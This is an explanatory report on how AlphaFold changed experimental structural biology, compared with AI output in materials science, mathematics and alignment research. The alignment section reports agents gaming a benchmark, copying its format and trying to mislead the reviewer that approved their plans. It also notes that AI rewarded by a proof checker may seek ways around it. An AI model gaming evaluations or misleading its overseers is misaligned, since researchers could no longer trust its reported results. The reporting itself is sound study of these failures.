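Laboratories did not cut back on experimental structures after 2021, although free predictions for almost every catalogued protein might have made further experiments seem not worth the cost. In 2025 they deposited a record 20,974 structures, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. Progress in co-folding programs depends on laboratories continuing to solve new structures, because the programs are least accurate where the PDB has few similar ones.

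### Structures released each year

The PDB usually releases a structure some months after a laboratory deposits it. RCSB PDB publishes the number released each year.

| Year | All methods | X-ray crystallography | Cryo-EM | NMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9,243 | 8,577 | 216 | 431 |
| 2016 | 10,804 | 9,921 | 412 | 449 |
| 2017 | 11,061 | 10,067 | 563 | 412 |
| 2018 | 11,169 | 9,853 | 882 | 392 |
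| 2019 | 11,479 | 9,618 | 1,451 | 380 |
| 2020 | 14,006 | 11,194 | 2,386 | 381 |
| 2021 | 12,585 | 9,237 | 2,951 | 360 |
| 2022 | 14,284 | 9,818 | 4,104 | 301 |
| 2023 | 14,499 | 9,582 | 4,576 | 272 |
| 2024 | 15,463 | 9,196 | 5,791 | 284 |
| 2025 | 17,629 | 10,083 | about 7,240 | about 235 |

The first column includes a few structures from other methods. The 2025 figures for cryo-EM and NMR are RCSB PDB's totals at the end of 2025 minus its totals at the end of 2024.

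Total output was 54% higher in 2025 than in 2019, and cryo-EM accounted for 94% of the increase. Crystallography output fell by only 2%, from an average of 9,865 structures a year in 2016–2019 to 9,670 in 2022–2025, according to RCSB PDB's counts. NMR output fell by more than a third between 2019 and 2025, but it had been declining since 2007, when RCSB PDB counted 965 new NMR structures.

Cryo-EM's growth began well before AlphaFold 2. By RCSB PDB's counts, output grew by an average of 55% a year from 2016 to 2020 and by about 25% a year from 2021 to 2025. But the yearly increase roughly doubled, from about 490 structures to about 1,070. Neither comparison isolates AlphaFold's effect, because cryo-EM itself was improving and spreading at the same time.

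The number of density maps is a better guide to cryo-EM's own growth, since a laboratory can produce a map without a predicted structure. In 2025, wwPDB released 10,000 entries in its cryo-EM map archive, the first time it had released that many in one year. The archive had taken 17 years, until 2019, to reach 10,000 entries in total. According to RCSB PDB, cryo-EM accounted for 54.5% of the structures deposited in the first quarter of 2026, and crystallography for 44.5%.

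### Delays, duplicates and the pandemic

The yearly totals lag behind laboratory work. Hill and Stein found a median of 11 months between collecting the data and depositing the structure, and another 5 months before its release. A typical structure released in mid-2022 therefore came from data collected in early 2021, before AlphaFold 2 was available. Predictions could have helped with the later steps of such a project but not with the decision to start it.

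The measured growth also depends on the starting year. Releases rose by 22% in 2020, when many laboratories were working on the coronavirus, and fell by 10% in 2021. The 2022 total was therefore 13% higher than in 2021 but almost unchanged from 2020.

Some laboratories also deposit hundreds of nearly identical structures on the same day, such as structures of one protein with many different compounds. Hill and Stein kept one structure from each such group, which reduced 234,092 entries to 171,605. They then removed 2,713 coronavirus structures and looked at deposits from 2017 to early 2024.

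After these corrections, laboratories deposited structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold 2's release as before it, or slightly faster. Journals, including *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*, also published papers on new structures at a similar rate. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not merely finishing old projects.

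AlphaFold may have affected experimental work even though the total stayed steady, because predictions could have made some experiments unnecessary and others easier, with the two effects cancelling out. To look for these effects, economists have compared researchers who used AlphaFold with those who did not, and proteins for which predictions helped a lot with those for which they helped little.

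### Researchers who built on AlphaFold

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study from the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. Google DeepMind supported the study, financially or otherwise, and commented on it, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

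The study covered 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. It used citations to trace who built on AlphaFold 2, either directly or through other papers. It also compared AlphaFold 2 with three groups of recent advances: other AI methods for predicting proteins, prediction methods without AI, and other innovations in structural biology. None of these was associated with as large an increase in structures as AlphaFold 2.

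The number of papers increased much less, by 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories, and the laboratory increase was only marginally significant. Researchers linked to AlphaFold 2 also worked on more unusual proteins and on more structures relevant to disease.

Selection could explain much of the difference, because a productive laboratory with good equipment may adopt a new tool sooner and would have produced more structures anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records and checked that their careers had been following similar paths, but they could not match them on plans or resources missing from the data. They acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect.

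Their own results are another reason for caution. Some papers cite AlphaFold 2 as a method and others only as background. If using the program had raised researchers' output of papers and citations, those who cited it as a method should have gained more, but the two groups' gains were mostly similar.

Even a real effect of this size would be hard to see in the archive's totals. About 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold 2. If the program had caused all of a 45% increase among those researchers, total output would have been higher by

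$$\frac{1}{0.795+0.205/1.45}-1\approx 7\%$$

That is less than the swings during the pandemic. The flat series is therefore compatible with the large gap between researchers, whether or not AlphaFold caused the gap.

Google DeepMind describes the study as independent and reports an increase of over 40% in submissions of "novel experimental protein structures". This combines two findings, because the 45% to 49% figure applies to all experimental structures and the study measured their novelty separately.

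### New proteins or familiar ones

Studies disagree about whether AlphaFold 2 led structural biologists toward unfamiliar proteins. Sun and colleagues sorted the PDB's proteins into clusters whose members shared at least 70% of their sequence. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited one from the same cluster more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After its release the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

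This estimate assumes that the decline would otherwise have continued at the same speed. Sun and colleagues found the change mainly among papers that cited AlphaFold and proteins that it predicted with high confidence, which suggests that AlphaFold played a role. But a crystallographer working on an unfamiliar protein has no similar experimental structure to use for phasing, and so has more reason to use AlphaFold and cite it. The change could therefore be concentrated in papers citing AlphaFold even if it had not influenced anyone's choice of protein.

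Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that experimental work had moved toward familiar proteins. For 530,495 proteins, they measured the share of residues that AlphaFold 2 predicted with high confidence. They then compared how deposits changed after AlphaFold 2's release for proteins with high and low shares.

| Type of experimental work | Estimated effect for a fully covered protein |
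|---|---|
| All deposits | Up 41% |
| Further structures of proteins already in the PDB | Up 64% |
| First structures of new proteins | No increase |

Laboratories produced more structures showing new conformational states and bound ligands, but fewer from protein families new to the archive and fewer with new folds. The proteins they solved for the first time were more often related to proteins with known structures.

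AlphaFold predicts proteins best when they have many known relatives, and such proteins might have attracted more work anyway. Mohnen and Gans allowed for this by letting proteins with different histories follow different trends after 2021. However, they found a clear increase in cryo-EM structures but no reliable change in crystal structures. If the growing use of cryo-EM favoured well-predicted proteins for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold, the 41% estimate would be too high.

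Part of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from differences in how they count. Suppose a team deposits 20 structures of one enzyme on the same day, each with a different drug candidate. Mohnen and Gans count 20 further deposits, while Sun and colleagues treat the whole batch as one project. More work of this kind would therefore raise Mohnen and Gans's count a lot but hardly change Sun and colleagues' novel share. Evidence that a decline has stopped is also not evidence of an increase. Both sets of results are compatible with a fairly steady flow of first structures alongside many more follow-up structures.

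Researchers still disagree about whether AlphaFold encouraged work on new protein families. In an analysis cited by Hill and Stein, Qian found that within narrow classes of proteins, structural biologists moved away from those AlphaFold predicted very well, especially where few other researchers needed the structure. Hill and Stein found little sign of this across the field. The average AlphaFold confidence score of the proteins that laboratories chose to solve fell by about one point, a small change given that scores typically varied by more than ten.

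There is more agreement that predictions helped with difficult projects. Sun and colleagues showed that projects whose papers cited AlphaFold 2 started with lower-resolution data. Their structures had worse R-free values than others overall, but equally good values at the same resolution, so the overall difference doesn't necessarily reflect careless work.

### Biologists who use structures

AlphaFold gave more new information to biologists who use structures than to those who solve them. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, the hand-checked part of UniProt, between 2017 and 2024. About 8% of Swiss-Prot proteins already had an experimental structure in 2021, so a prediction added little. For most of the rest, the prediction was the first direct structural information. Hill and Stein then counted papers about each protein, excluding those that reported its structure.

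Their comparison uses the ratio of two growth rates:

$$\text{relative change}=\frac{U_{\text{after}}/U_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{after}}/S_{\text{before}}}-1$$

where U is the number of papers on proteins without an earlier experimental structure and S is the number on proteins with one. The result was an increase of 16% to 25% over the period after the release, and 35% to 40% in 2024 alone. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2021.

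A relative increase of 22% could mean that research on the first group grew by 22% while research on the second stayed level, or that the first stayed level while the second fell by 18%. The result shows that research shifted toward the first group, but the total amount may not have increased.

Hill and Stein attribute the change to AlphaFold partly because papers on the first group cited it about 50% more often. But by 2024 only about 2% of all the papers cited any of the main AlphaFold publications, which is too few to account for a shift of 35% or more. Either many biologists looked up a structure without citing AlphaFold, which is plausible because UniProt displays the predictions on its own pages, or something else also drew attention to these proteins.

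The AlphaFold Database left out proteins shorter than 15 amino acids, which allowed a second test. Among short proteins with no experimental structure, research grew much faster on those just long enough to receive a prediction. This is evidence that the predictions increased research, but the estimated relative increase for 2024 ranges from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

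### Which experimental steps became faster

Predictions sped up the analysis of experimental data much more than the work needed to obtain it.

| Step | What predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing where to cut the protein | Easier, though the effect on success rates is unclear |
| Making and purifying the protein | Little |
| Growing crystals or freezing samples | Little |
| Collecting data | Little; automation and better equipment mattered more |
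| Phasing and building the model | Much faster for many proteins |
| Testing what the protein does | Better choice of experiments, but no faster tests |

The benefit was greatest for projects that had good data but no phases. Among crystal structures with no detectable relative in the PDB, just under half relied on molecular replacement before AlphaFold 2. Hill and Stein found that this share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. Andrei Lupas's group, which had been stuck with unphased data for a decade, was an extreme example.

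Most failed projects never reach phasing. At the structural genomics centre in Seattle, 726 of 4,178 cloned targets had crystallized, and about half of the crystals diffracted well enough to use. If the centre had immediately solved a structure from every usable crystal, it would have obtained about 363 crystal structures instead of 226. That would have raised its success rate only from about 5% of cloned targets to 9%, because the rest had failed or stalled before phasing.

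Other structural genomics programmes had similar losses. Mohnen and Gans report that the US Protein Structure Initiative deposited structures in the PDB for fewer than 3% of its selected targets. Each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. A free prediction does little to reduce the cost of producing proteins that turn out to be insoluble or will not crystallize.

Data collection has become much faster in some projects. OpenBind, a British-led consortium that studies how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, made 800 measurements in seven months, according to Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery*. Datasets of that size had often taken several years. The consortium combined automated chemistry with rapid crystallography at Diamond Light Source, the UK's synchrotron. This approach works best on a protein that already crystallizes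 reliably, so it does not solve the problem of getting crystals in the first place.

The steps after structure determination can take even longer. Laboratories first reported the structure of HIV protease, an enzyme the virus needs to replicate, in 1989, and US regulators approved saquinavir, the first drug to block it, in 1995. Six years was exceptionally quick, because regulators had shortened their reviews during the AIDS epidemic. Researchers still had to design molecules, test them for toxicity and run clinical trials, and an earlier structure would not have removed any of those tasks.

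Biologists also have to establish that a protein matters in a disease, often by disabling its gene in cells or animals, before chemists have much reason to look for a drug against it. Hill and Stein suggest this may explain why AlphaFold increased basic research on poorly studied proteins but had no detectable effect on early drug testing in its first three years. If so, drug research may follow once biologists understand these proteins better, although the data do not yet show this.

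### Producing the data that models lack

An experiment can show a protein under particular conditions, such as with a drug bound or at a certain acidity. Co-folding programs need many such examples for training. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind’s first data and model release marks a milestone* attributes AI's "muted" impact on drug discovery to a worldwide shortage of such data.

OpenBind has nine partners, including Diamond and EMBL-EBI, and aims to build the world's largest open collection of data on how small molecules bind to proteins. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026) announced its first dataset and an AI model, both published in May 2026. The release contained 925 observations of binding in crystals, from 699 compounds, according to Instruct's *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026). It also included measured binding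 strengths for 601 compounds.

OpenBind's 601 binding measurements are useful because they come with crystal structures of the same compounds, so a program can learn how a change in a molecule's position relates to a change in its binding strength. The consortium also produced them with one set of methods, which makes them easier to compare than public measurements. Their number alone would add little to the millions of binding measurements already used to train Boltz-2.

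Pharmaceutical companies have many more structures of proteins bound to drug candidates, but keep most of them private. OpenFold3's developers intended to train it on these structures, which could improve predictions for the companies' own projects. The training would not add the structures to the PDB, and outside researchers could not use them to test the resulting model.

These efforts also favour proteins that drug researchers already study. They can supply more ligands and conformational states, which Mohnen and Gans found were increasing anyway, but they do little to fill gaps in unexplored protein families. A laboratory that solves the first structure in a remote family improves the training data for every later model but receives little of that benefit. Mohnen and Gans argue that laboratories will therefore do too little of this work if they follow their own incentives.

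### Funding, jobs and training

Structural biologists had reason to worry that funders would treat protein structures as a solved problem. Deposits in the PDB reached a record in 2025, so experimental work had not collapsed, but much of it depended on grants and equipment from earlier years. A cut in new grants could take several years to reduce the number of deposits.

Some governments have continued to pay for new structures. The UK's science department put £8 million into OpenBind, according to Oxford University's student newspaper, Cherwell (2026). But the money was for data to train AI, so it is weaker evidence that governments support laboratories studying individual proteins.

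Hill and Stein also consider whether structural biologists continued these experiments partly because they had the skills and secure jobs to do so. Leading journals still published the results, which suggests that other scientists valued them. But reviewers are often specialists in the same field, so publication alone cannot show that each structure was worth its cost.

The organizers of CASP, which had provided the clearest evidence of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, had a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that ended on 31 May 2025. NIH had funded them since 2012 and gave them $638,990 in the 2024 financial year, according to its *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Greener (2025), a researcher in structural bioinformatics, wrote in October 2025 that CASP had struggled for money until Google gave it a reprieve.

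CASP went ahead with its seventeenth round in 2026. The timing of the lost grant does not show that NIH considered structure prediction solved. Still, a public test of prediction programs had come to rely on funding from a company whose own program many entrants used. Blind judging protects the scores from favouritism, but the organizers could still lose this funding if the company decided to stop paying.

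There is less evidence on jobs. Greener wrote that many companies had assembled biological research groups and sometimes later laid them off. Hill and Stein cite a study by Cavalli of academic laboratories that were already working on protein prediction when the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018. The laboratories run by life scientists responded by hiring more computer scientists. Neither source shows how many experimental structural biologists gained or lost jobs because of AlphaFold 2.

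AlphaFold 2 also seems to have helped some researchers' careers more than others. According to Hill and Stein, Yu found that productive researchers adopted it more readily, which widened the citation gap between more-cited and less-cited structural biologists.

Training in experimental methods has continued alongside courses on reading predictions. RCSB PDB advertised two half-day workshops in Calgary for August 2026, one on depositing and checking experimental structures and one on models that combine data from cryo-EM and from chemical links between nearby residues. Researchers use this combination to study large assemblies that one method cannot resolve alone.

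## 2023 to 2026: Comparing AlphaFold with AI output in materials science, mathematics and alignment research

Structural biologists had decades of practice in checking protein models before AlphaFold 2 produced 200 million more. Management researchers call this kind of readiness absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as the ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. They argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends largely on what it already knows about the subject, and cited evidence that firms doing their own research make better use of other people's.

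Crystallographers, who already relied on molecular replacement, could use AlphaFold's predictions at once, while early drug testing hardly changed. From 2023, other fields also began to receive AI output in bulk, and some were less prepared to check it than structural biology had been.

### Whether AlphaFold is a model or an exception

Demis Hassabis has presented AlphaFold as a pattern that other sciences can follow. In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, he said the approach suits problems with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator.

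Earlier that year, Jennifer Listgarten, a computational biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued that such problems are rare. In *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT as a 'scientist'* (2024), she described protein structure prediction as unusual in biology because researchers could state the problem precisely, had spent decades collecting suitable data, and agreed on how to measure success.

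The two lists are nearly the same, so the disagreement is mostly about how many other problems meet the conditions. Both lists describe what a developer needs to build a good system but leave out what users need once they have its output. Structural biology happened to have both, partly because the experiments that filled the PDB and supplied AlphaFold's training data also gave laboratories the methods and software for testing its predictions.

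Four things help show how ready a field is to use AI output: what its researchers received, whether each item came with a confidence estimate, how much work it takes to check an item, and whether the researchers already had the tools and skills to use what they received.

### Predicted crystals

On 29 November 2023 *Nature* published two papers on new inorganic compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the energy of a crystal from the arrangement of its atoms. They reported 2.2 million new structures that appeared stable when compared with earlier data, of which about 380,000 remained stable when compared with one another.

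In such calculations, a compound is stable if it has less energy than any mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms. The test is the sign of

$$\Delta E=E_{\text{compound}}-\min\sum_k x_k E_k$$

where E is energy per atom, x is the share of the atoms in each competing compound, and the minimum covers every mixture with the right overall composition. A negative value means that the compound should not break down into the others. A newly discovered competitor can make a compound that looked stable unstable, which is why the 2.2 million shrank to 380,000.

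Each GNoME structure therefore came with a number for its energy at absolute zero, which is a narrower measure than AlphaFold's pLDDT. It does not give the chance that a chemist can make the compound, or the steps for making it. AlphaFold's users also knew that nearly all of their proteins existed and wanted to know their shapes. Nobody had shown that most of GNoME's crystals could exist, although other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals in the GNoME set.

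The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, which made them impractical as materials. Cheetham and Seshadri thought that the method was promising but that its developers needed more expertise in synthesis and crystallography. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted compounds that other laboratories had made.

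### A robot laboratory and its mistakes

The second *Nature* paper addressed the effort that checking requires. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues described the A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, California, where robots mixed powders, heated them and measured X-ray diffraction from the products. Software then compared the patterns with the intended compounds. The group reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days. At 58 attempts every 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's most stable crystals.

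In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined each of the A-Lab's products and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

The predictions placed each element at its own sites in the crystal. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same sites at random. Heat favours this arrangement, because there are many more ways to be random than to be ordered. If two elements share a set of sites equally, disorder lowers the free energy per site by

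$$kT\ln 2$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C, a common temperature for making such compounds, this is about 0.076 electronvolts. If a quarter of the atoms sit on shared sites, the gain is 0.019 electronvolts per atom. GNoME's typical error in predicting energies was about 0.011, so the neglected effect can be larger than the error that its developers had worked to reduce.

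Powder diffraction can miss the difference between an ordered compound and its disordered version. A powder contains tiny crystals in every orientation, so the three-dimensional pattern of spots collapses into a single line of peaks, many of which overlap. The ordered compound's pattern often differs only by a few weak extra peaks. Leeman and colleagues found that automated analysis of these patterns was not yet reliable.

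Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said that the project had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. By that standard, the robots' work counts as a success whether or not the compounds were new. As a test of the predictions, the experiment depended on the quality of the analysis, and nobody yet had a dependable automatic way to check the result. Crystallographers had already learned that their own structures depended on sound analysis, and had responded by holding back data for testing and adopting standard validation reports.

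### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians received their largest batch of AI output on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

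The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because people had been reading them for only four days.

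The three withdrawals also show how errors spread in mathematics. A wrong lemma invalidates every proof that depends on it, whereas a wrong structure in the AlphaFold Database doesn't affect the other entries. The 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) depends on two other new results from the same release.

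OpenAI's announcement contains no estimate of how likely each proof is to be correct. Many of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, which is stronger evidence than an estimate. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The main risk is then that the computer has checked a different theorem from the one in the paper.

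According to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, around 45% of the papers had some Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. The post advises readers to run some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI, and says nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release. Lean had contained a bug that could have let through a false proof, and an AI system rewarded for passing a check may look for ways around it.

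Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one paper, on an algebra conjecture open since 1960, the code proves a corollary but omits the main theorem. A reader who knows only that a paper "has Lean code" could miss this, much as a biologist who looks only at pLDDT can miss a wrongly placed domain.

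Checking a theorem's formal statement can be quick. One 199-page manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. An expert can read those lines in minutes and let the computer check the proof. For the papers without code, someone has to follow the whole argument.

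### Checking a proof and understanding it

Mathematicians already had much of what they needed when the manuscripts arrived, because Lean users had spent years building Mathlib, a shared library of checked definitions and theorems. AI then made Mathlib usable by people who had never learned Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Kevin Buzzard, who introduced the post, wrote that he would probably not have believed this in 2024.

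Avigad, Buzzard and five other Lean experts had reservations about calls to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they expect great benefits from a coordinated effort but lasting damage from a careless one. Later proofs will depend on the definitions in a shared library, so a bad definition is much harder to remove than a bad paper.

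Mathematicians also want more than correct results. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving problems a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, Lean helps mathematicians recognize a correct result, but they still have to assimilate it.

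A biologist does not need to know why AlphaFold put a residue where it did if the density map agrees, but a mathematician usually reads a proof for its ideas, which may also solve the next problem. Some results are useful even without understanding the proof, since anyone can cite a checked theorem as a step in another argument. Four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite the result on the zeta function.

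A blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer thought most of the manuscripts, perhaps all, were hard for even experts to read, and expected readable versions to take time. AI may shorten the wait, since a colleague of the blogger got a better version of one paper by asking another company's model, Claude, to rewrite it. OpenAI has promised to improve the writing in future releases and to pay for workshops on understanding major results.

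A proof checker also cannot show where a proof's ideas came from, so finding an uncredited source still takes someone who knows the literature. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints that earlier OpenAI papers used other people's ideas without proper citation. OpenAI answered that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

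### Alignment failures that benchmarks can measure

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of its tasks have a clear score, and AI agents have done well on them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known failures, including deceiving users, flattering their opinions and obeying disguised harmful requests.

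For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw how the result scored on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

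$$c=\frac{s_{\text{trained}}-s_{\text{original}}}{1-s_{\text{original}}}$$

If training raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, c is 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the c values, so an agent could not win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. A method with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.31, while the ordinary average would be 0.40. A method that fails to improve the model's score on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

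The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, much as crystallographers hold back some of their diffraction data. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in simulated conversations designed to provoke them. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

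Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods and the people could not. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the agents only had to score above zero to win.

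The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 2 points, the luckiest would look about 5 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers $150.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of these attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to win might get past such checks. AlphaFold's users had to look for errors in its predictions, but not for cheating.

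In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in simulated audits. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The score covers only the ten failures, so the two models may have differed more in general safety.

### Judging research proposals

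Alignment researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make this choice as experienced researchers would. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

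Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The final benchmark kept 92 pairs in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points, and agreement on those pairs was about 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 points, so this result is only narrowly better than chance. None of the other models was clearly better than chance. The small number of pairs also makes it hard to rank the models.

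Baig and colleagues found some causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

These results show only that the models disagreed with the researchers, not that they chose worse research. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Longer reviews might raise agreement among people, but they would not show whether the preferred project would have succeeded.

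### The cases side by side

| AI output | What users received | Confidence estimate for each item | Cost of a check | Existing tools and skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Structures of proteins, nearly all known to exist | Well-calibrated scores for residues and domain positions | Often months for a new structure, but little for a laboratory that has data | Molecular replacement, density maps, validation reports |
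| GNoME | Crystals that mostly nobody had made | Calculated energy, but no chance of successful synthesis | Synthesis and expert analysis | Databases and diffraction, but often no recipe |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Proofs, some hard to read | None announced; Lean code for under half | Little with good Lean code, otherwise expert reading | Lean and Mathlib, newly usable by most mathematicians |
| Methods for reducing alignment failures | Ways to train a model | Scores on several benchmarks | About half an hour of training, plus tests | Public benchmarks and automated audits |
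| Research proposals | Plans for future work | None shown to be reliable | Often months of work, with an uncertain result | Reviewers who often disagree |

Crystallographers could check AlphaFold's predictions routinely because they were already collecting the data for their own projects. Checking a prediction from scratch was slow and expensive. Materials chemists were not already running comparable experiments on GNoME's compounds, so they had to start a new project to test each one.

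### Why a proposal has no density map

A crystallographer can see which loop of a predicted structure is wrong by checking it against a density map of the same protein. A research proposal, by contrast, describes work that nobody has done. A team that carries it out learns how that project went, but not how the rejected projects would have gone, or whether a failure came from a poor idea, poor execution or bad luck.

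Learning more would take a discouraging number of projects. Suppose one kind of proposal succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 290 projects of each kind. If each project took one person four months, as in the fellowship that supplied the human proposals behind TASTE, the test would take nearly 200 person-years.

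Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks, in which experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks that people misjudge in consistent ways. If developers train an AI system to win approval from human judges on these tasks, its remaining mistakes will be the ones the judges tend to miss.

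Chen and colleagues use crisp benchmarks, which are the closest thing alignment research has to a density map. A researcher can train a model, measure it and use a hidden test to catch overfitting. But researchers want the model to behave well in use, and the benchmark measures its behaviour only in a test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm just to see what it does. Judging how well a good score predicts behaviour in that position is itself a fuzzy task.

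Combining results is fuzzy too. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in 10 billion. But if all ten relied on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. AI agents built on the same model may share many assumptions, and readers might not notice them.

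Many sciences correct such misjudgments over time, as later experiments expose them. A crystallographer who trusts a bad prediction, for example, usually loses some time. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because a developer who trusts a wrong safety assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research that people have finished too recently for it to appear in the systems' training data. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes close to this. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same topics and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete plans.

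A good idea that nobody tried would count as a miss in this test. To allow for that, experts compared AI proposals with published papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals lower, especially on chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas matched no published paper. This suggests the unmatched ideas were weaker, though the evidence again rests on experts' opinions of work that nobody had carried out.
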